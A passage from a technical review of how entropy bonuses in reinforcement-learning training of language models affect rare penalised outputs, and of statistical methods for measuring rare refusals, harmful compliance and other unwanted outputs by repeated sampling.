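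Hu and colleagues say that this sum is only a diagnostic. It overstates the force on the model because the change in a token's logit is also multiplied by the token's probability, as in the gradient for a single choice. The push on a token with a probability of one in ten billion is therefore tiny. The count of likely tokens also doesn't show how much probability the tail has. The remaining tokens could have 15% between them if each were just below one in a million, or they could have close to zero.

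In a more direct test, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and changed only which tokens counted towards the entropy. The scores are for AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Tokens that count towards the bonus | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no bonus) | 57.92% |
| The whole vocabulary | 53.23% |
| Likely tokens only | 58.13% |

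Removing the tail from the bonus eliminated the drop in score, as the researchers' explanation predicts. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the drop was worth less than two problems and they did not repeat the training runs to see how much scores vary by chance. Two of the scores are also impossible with the stated method of eight answers per problem, though they would be possible with 32.

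### The opposite problem, entropy collapse

Without an entropy bonus, a model's entropy often drops sharply during training that rewards correct answers, and its responses to a question become nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Shen proves that, for a softmax policy, the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy of the whole response, so a model with very little entropy can learn only very slowly.

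In one of Shen's experiments, a model trained with GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test scores stopped improving at about the same time. Huang and colleagues found that, without an entropy bonus, the probability of the most likely token soon rose to about 99% on both MATH and Countdown.

The effect of collapse on a penalised action depends on which action the model has settled on. If it has settled on a safe one, the penalised action becomes rarer. But suppose it gives the penalised action 99.9% of the probability, and GRPO compares 16 responses to each prompt. In 98% of groups, all 16 responses take the penalised action and receive the same reward, so GRPO gives each of them a score of zero. A larger penalty makes no difference in those groups, because they contain no other action to compare with. Escaping requires some randomness, which an entropy bonus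 can provide.

Many widely used methods have no entropy bonus. Shen (2025) notes that GRPO, its variant DAPO and several methods based on the older REINFORCE algorithm leave it out, unlike the usual practice in robotics and games. Researchers can still add one, and some adjust its coefficient during training to hold entropy near a target. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues report strong results both with and without explicit bonuses and conclude that the bonuses' importance depends heavily on context. They do not estimate what share of training runs use one, so the experiments with plain bonuses may not reflect how most current models are trained.

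### Rewarding entropy only among likely tokens

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the benefit of randomness without encouraging nonsense. Huang and colleagues calculate the entropy only over a small set of likely tokens, which they call the trust region. One version uses the two most probable tokens, and the other uses the smallest set with a combined probability of 99%. They rescale the probabilities in the set to sum to 1 before calculating the bonus. With the 99% version, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.3% on Countdown and from 73.5% to 74.3% on MATH.

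A token outside the set gets no bonus, but its probability can still rise because all tokens share one softmax. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 98%, the second has 1% and the tail has 1%, and the bonus covers only the first two. If each token has its own adjustable logit, the bonus lowers the first logit and raises the second by the same amount. By the time the first token is nine times as likely as the second, the tail has grown to 2.9%, although its own logits have not changed. The reward may push the tail back down, but the restricted bonus alone does not keep it at 1%.

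A penalised token can also be inside the set. Huang and colleagues multiply the bonus by the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by the logarithm of the set size, to keep it on the same scale as an ordinary bonus. For a set of two tokens this factor is about 17, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.017. If the two tokens are a safe one and a penalised one with a gap of 0.1, the policy chooses the penalised token 0.3% of the time. With an ordinary bonus and a coefficient of 0.001, it would almost never do so. Doubling the gap reduces the rate under the restricted bonus to 0.0009%, so the rate still falls exponentially towards zero as the gap grows.

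The 99% version is safer in this case. Once the safe token alone reaches 99% probability, it is the only token in the set and the bonus is zero. Further training can then keep lowering the penalised token's probability without the bonus pushing it back up.

Shen's method, AEnt, also leaves out unlikely tokens, but in the language-model experiments it dropped only the bottom quarter or third of the vocabulary, leaving about 100,000 tokens or more. In the example with one good token and α at 0.1, reducing the number of bad tokens from 150,000 to 100,000 lowers their combined rate only from 87% to 82%. AEnt still scored higher than an ordinary bonus, averaging 46.8% instead of 45.2% in the smaller of two training setups, so its advantage probably does not come mainly from removing unlikely tokens.

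### Adjusting the coefficient

AEnt also changes the coefficient during training. In one experiment, it raised the coefficient when the entropy of the remaining tokens fell below 0.15 nats and lowered it when the entropy rose above 0.24. With a constant coefficient, entropy later rose sharply and responses grew longer, repeating patterns of reasoning that did not improve the score. Adjusting the coefficient prevented this, though test scores were similar either way.

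An entropy target can set a floor on the rate of penalised actions if the coefficient can grow with the penalty, as in the earlier SAC calculations. AEnt avoids this by capping the coefficient, at 0.009 in the same experiment. With one safe and one penalised token, an entropy of 0.15 nats corresponds to choosing the penalised token about 3.4% of the time. The coefficient can hold the rate there only while the gap is below about 0.03. With a gap of 0.1, the coefficient reaches its limit and the optimal rate falls to about 0.0015%.

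Jiang and colleagues instead subtract a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the current entropy and its level at the start of training. This pushes entropy up when it is below that level and down when it is above it. The upward push acts like an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 2β(H₀ − H), where β is the weight of the penalty, H₀ is the initial entropy and H is the current entropy. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so this coefficient is at most 2βH₀, and a large enough reward gap can still make a penalised token as rare as desired.

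### Acting on selected positions

The model is nearly certain of the next token in most places in a response, but less certain at words such as "Then" or "Once", where the reasoning can take a new direction. Jiang and colleagues apply their entropy term only at these uncertain positions, and only among likely tokens. Their method, SIREN, combines this term with the penalty on changes in entropy. They sampled several answers to each problem and scored the most common one. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 54.6% with SIREN and 49.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus.

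Selecting tokens and positions was not enough to keep training stable. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the penalty on changes in entropy with an ordinary reward for entropy, the score fell to 44.3%, and entropy rose too far even with a coefficient of 0.0001. This may be because their set of likely tokens depends on the current policy, so more tokens enter the set and receive the bonus as the probabilities become more even.

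Applying the entropy bonus only at selected positions removes it where the model is otherwise certain, so only the penalty acts on a penalised token there. But some methods select where the reward applies, which can keep the penalty from reducing a penalised token's probability. Forking-Tokens, which Huang and colleagues used for comparison, updates the policy only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. If the model chooses between a safe token and a penalised one with a probability of 0.1%, the entropy is just 0.008 nats, so the position will usually be left out. The penalty then has no direct effect there, whatever its size, although updates elsewhere may change the token's probability through the shared network.

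KL-Cov, another method in the same comparison, can slow the removal of a penalised token. It discourages changes to the policy at the 20% of tokens where probability and reward are most strongly related. A rare token that brings a large penalty fits this description well, since both its probability and its reward are far below average. KL-Cov compares each new policy only with the previous one, so the token's probability still falls.

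Hu and colleagues try to get variety from whole responses instead of individual tokens. In their method, Info-GRPO, half of the training prompts include a random number from 1 to 10. Training rewards low entropy on these prompts, so that each number leads to a fairly definite line of reasoning. It also gives a weaker bonus for high entropy on the original prompts. The trained model scored 62.08% on AIME24, and its entropy fell faster than under ordinary GRPO, which should make unlikely tokens rarer overall. However, people use the original prompts after training, and the bonus on those still covers the whole vocabulary.

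### Useless tokens and penalised outputs

The bad tokens in these experiments are mostly useless ones that spoil an answer, so a response that would have earned 1 point earns 0. A heavy explicit penalty would widen that gap. With coefficients this small, the softmax formula predicts that even a 1-point penalty would nearly eliminate the penalised output. But training seldom samples a rare output, so it seldom applies the penalty. If a run generates 2,048 responses per step, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, an output that occurs in one response in 100,000 appears only about once every 49 steps.

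Penalised outputs such as harmful instructions or false claims are also coherent, unlike useless tokens. A model that chose evenly from 150,000 tokens would write a particular five-token phrase with a probability of about 10^−26. Flattening the whole distribution therefore produces gibberish and makes almost any particular harmful sentence less likely. Restricted bonuses instead encourage variety among tokens that are plausible in context, which are the tokens that make up a coherent harmful sentence. They could therefore reduce nonsense but make a penalised sentence more common than an ordinary bonus does. The experiments with restricted bonuses did not test this.

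The experiments measured accuracy, entropy and the probability of the most likely token, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Most of the tests sampled at a temperature of 0.6 or excluded unlikely tokens, which hides rare choices that the trained policy would make at a temperature of 1.

A third task in the study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a test with penalties. A separate model scored each response for how well it matched human preferences. For the smaller language model, the scores ranged from −3.5 to 4, so a poor response could lose points. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered the average score from 3.24 to 3.19. The average alone does not show whether most responses became very slightly worse or about 0.7% of them fell from the average to the lowest possible score.

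## Measuring rare choices by sampling language models repeatedly

A researcher can estimate how often a trained language model makes a particular bad choice by sending it the same prompt many times and counting the responses that contain that choice. The count alone does not explain why the model makes the choice. Changing the sampling temperature can help explain why, but temperature acts on single tokens, and a choice such as refusing a request usually spans many tokens.

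### Temperature on tokens and temperature on choices

If a model answers with one of two letters, a single token determines its choice, and sampling at temperature T raises the odds of each letter to the power 1/T. A penalised letter with a probability of 1% at T = 1 therefore has a probability of 9.1% at T = 2 and 0.01% at T = 0.5.

Longer responses can behave very differently. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a request with one of four tokens. Three have a probability of 20% each and lead to a refusal, while the fourth has a probability of 40% and leads to an answer. The table compares the model's refusal rate with the rate it would have if temperature acted directly on the choice between refusing and answering.

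| Temperature | Refusals, temperature on tokens | Refusals, temperature on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Here the model answers under greedy decoding, although it refuses 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.

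Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the token temperature differs from making probable whole responses more probable, and say that the two are commonly confused. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and a single possible continuation, while another has a probability of 60% and three equally likely continuations. Greedy decoding takes the second opening and produces a response with a probability of 20%, although the most probable response has a probability of 40%. At a token temperature of 0.5, the first opening has a probability of 31%, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them to sum to one would give it 57%.

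*When are likely answers right?* (2026) points out that a low temperature also leaves every response possible, unlike truncated sampling, though it makes unlikely responses rarer.

### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Larsen collected 20 responses from each model to each of 876 prompts from two standard test sets, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

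A prompt counts as a flip if its five responses at a given temperature do not all receive the same label. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
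| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

A change from a refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip, so the flip rate is not the rate of harmful answers. Across all 20 responses, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but only 11.4% did if partial answers count as refusals. The flip rate grows with the number of responses. If each response has an independent 1% chance of an unusual label, five responses disagree 4.9% of the time and twenty disagree 18% of the time.

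Even greedy decoding, which in principle is deterministic, can give different responses to the same prompt because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response then diverges. At a temperature of 0, Llama 3.1 produced five identical responses for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%.

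Some flips come from errors in the judge's labels. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, yet the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts. The judge therefore caused at least nine of this model's 81 flips at a temperature of 0. If it were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81. Llama 3.1 gave five identical responses to 643 prompts, and the judge was inconsistent on only one of them, so judge errors probably explain few of that model's flips.

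The rise from 7.8% to 19.4% is better evidence of sampling noise, because the prompts and the judge stayed the same. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Of these, 89% fell below Larsen's threshold, which requires at least 16 of 20 responses to have the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. A fixed share of random choices would affect every topic, whereas a softmax policy varies its choices mainly when two options have similar values. The results fit the softmax pattern better, although Larsen had no access to the rewards that developers used in training.

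A higher temperature did not always make harmful answers more common. The rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, with 3.0% of responses, even though the mean flip rate was highest there. Larsen suggests that some responses at this temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request.

### Gambles and games

Experiments that offer a model a clear choice between options help separate noise from preference. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a task similar to the "picking pennies" bet. One option always gave 0 points. The other gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1. Players chose 100 times and saw both options' results after each choice.

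The 110 people in the study each faced one of four such tasks. In this one, people took the risky option 71% of the time and the models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented earlier rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky tried temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2 and report very little effect, though they give no figures. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the models' high rates.

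The rule "take the option that paid more in the last round" matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this task, compared with 67% of people's. A player who always followed it would take the risky option after every gain, or 90% of the time. Raising the loss from 10 points to 1,000 would not change this rate, because the rule depends only on which option paid more. A deterministic rule can therefore produce a floor on the rate of risky choices without any noise. Horowitz and Plonsky did not vary the loss in this task, and the models might abandon the rule if the loss were large enough.

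Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, estimated how consistently players choose the option with the higher estimated value. Their measure is much like the inverse temperature of a softmax policy. They compared five models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In the first, players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid more immediately but lost more through occasional penalties. In the second, they bet on whether a red or a blue box hid a coin. In the third, they matched cards by a hidden rule that sometimes changed.

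| Model | Consistency with card decks | Consistency with coin bets | Consistency with changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher than people | Not clearly higher | Higher |
| o4-mini | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher | Not clearly higher | Higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Higher | Not clearly higher | Higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher | Higher | Not clearly higher |

Consistency depended on the task as well as the model, so a rate measured in one task may not hold in another. The consistency estimate also counts any pattern missing from the fitted formula as noise, so a low estimate does not prove that choices are random.

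Some of the models' habits look like stable preferences. In the coin task, all five nearly always chose the more common colour, even when six boxes had one colour and four had the other. A person who matched probabilities would then choose it only 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, while Gemini usually bet less than 30%. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found the same general patterns, but they ran each version only ten times, which is too few to detect a small change in a rare choice.

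In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six newer models randomise when a game rewards it. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions. One wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player. When the prizes for the two actions are equal, each player should choose each action half the time.

With a temperature of 1 and reasoning switched on, each model chose either action about half the time in the equal-prize game, but this even split came almost entirely from averaging over prompts. Foster used 12 versions of the prompt that swapped the letters and the order of the actions. As the player who wants to match, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96% of theirs. When Foster quadrupled that player's prize for matching on one action,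 the models chose that action at least 95% of the time, although the theoretical answer was still 50%.

In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, such as 10%. When the models reasoned first and the letters had unequal probabilities, four models always chose the likelier letter, and the other two did so about 99% of the time. All six came close to the stated probabilities when they could use a random-number tool. Sampling tokens at a temperature of 1 therefore did little to randomise their choices, even when the prompt asked for randomness.

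The results were noisier when three open models answered the matching-pennies prompts with a single letter and no reasoning. For Qwen3.8, the less common action's average share on a given prompt rose from 9.3% at a temperature of 0.25 to 31.4% at 1.25. For Gemma 4, it rose only from 1.5% to 6.9%, even though the temperature went up to 1.5. Temperature acts directly on the choice when the answer is a single letter, but its effect depends on how strongly the model prefers one letter.

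### What a clean series of runs shows

When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 single-letter answers. The true rate could still be above zero, but a count of zero limits how high it could plausibly be.

If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a penalised choice is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean series would occur only 5% of the time:

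(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about

3 / n.

| Runs without a penalised choice | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

To show that a rate is below one in 1,000, a researcher therefore needs about 3,000 runs without the penalised choice. If that choice appears once in the 3,000 runs, the upper bound rises to 0.16%, and the researcher needs about 4,750 runs in total, with no second occurrence, to bring it back to 0.1%. In Larsen's experiment, five refusals of a single prompt at one temperature are still compatible with a compliance rate of up to 45%.

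The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If the test runs one prompt 3,000 times, the bound covers that prompt at that temperature. Running 3,000 prompts once each instead bounds the average rate over the kind of prompts in the test, which can be low even if some prompts nearly always trigger the penalised choice. If one prompt in 10,000 always triggers it, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including such a prompt. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds little information because the runs are nearly identical.

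Labelling errors also matter more as the rate gets smaller. If the judge misses half of the penalised choices, the bound doubles. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless responses, 3,000 clean runs produce about six false alarms, more than the three penalised choices expected at a true rate of one in 1,000. Someone therefore has to check the flagged responses and a sample of the rest.

### Outputs too rare to sample

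Sampling becomes impractical for much smaller rates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that n samples almost always give an estimate of zero if the true rate is far below 1/n, whether that rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the probability of a specific text without sampling, by feeding the text to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 10% each, its probability is one in ten billion. But a model can express the same penalised choice in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is only a lower limit on the rate of that choice.

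Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts than they test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score,

−log(−log p),

and rank the prompts. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score tends to rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

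Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% each have a failure probability p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a failure probability of about 1.7%.

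The researchers used 900 samples to predict risks at 90,000 samples, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is enough to warn of a problem but not to certify a precise rate. The forecasts can also vary with the particular prompts in the test, and they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution.

Other methods estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares such methods on small language models for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. One method searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how rarely those inputs occur, but for the rarest tokens it often finds none and estimates the probability as zero. Another uses the model's activations, the numbers it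 computes while processing an input. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations give a million combinations. This method treats the parts as independent, which they may not be, and tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps with a 10% probability each give a combined probability of one in a million. At each step, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. This method had less bias than the recombination method, but recombination did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Both methods approximate how activations vary, so an error in that approximation can distort the result.

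These tests use greedy decoding, so the model's response to a given input involves no sampling. The rate is still above zero because some rare inputs lead to the token every time.

### Telling noise from preference

A nonzero rate of penalised choices alone therefore does not show exploration noise. The model may choose the action with high probability on a few prompts, or it may follow a rule that ignores the penalty. Judge errors and rounding differences can also contribute. To separate these causes, a researcher can run the same model on the same prompts at several temperatures, including greedy decoding, with many runs per prompt and no truncated sampling. The table gives the expected average rates for three causes that each produce a 1% rate at temperature 1.

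| Cause | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of sampling one penalised token on every prompt | 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.1% |
| A firm preference on 1% of prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% | About 1% |
| An outside program that forces the choice in 1% of runs | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average rates for a firm preference and an outside program look almost the same, but running each prompt repeatedly shows the difference. A firm preference produces the penalised choice nearly every time on a few prompts and almost never on the rest, while the outside program produces it about 1% of the time on every prompt.

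These predictions are clearest when one token determines the choice. For longer responses, the rate can rise or fall as the temperature falls, as in the example with four openings. Greedy decoding would be misleading in that example, because it produces an answer even though most sampled responses are refusals. Researchers should also record the most common choice among many sampled responses.

A penalised choice that becomes rarer at low temperatures does not necessarily come from an entropy bonus. A language model learns to give some probability to many continuations before reinforcement learning begins, and it samples from them with or without a bonus. To test whether the bonus is responsible, a researcher would have to train two copies that differ only in the entropy coefficient and sample both at the same temperature. If a single token determines the choice and both copies reach the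 optimum, halving the coefficient should reduce a rate of 1% to about 0.01%. If both copies still make the choice 1% of the time, the bonus is probably not the cause.
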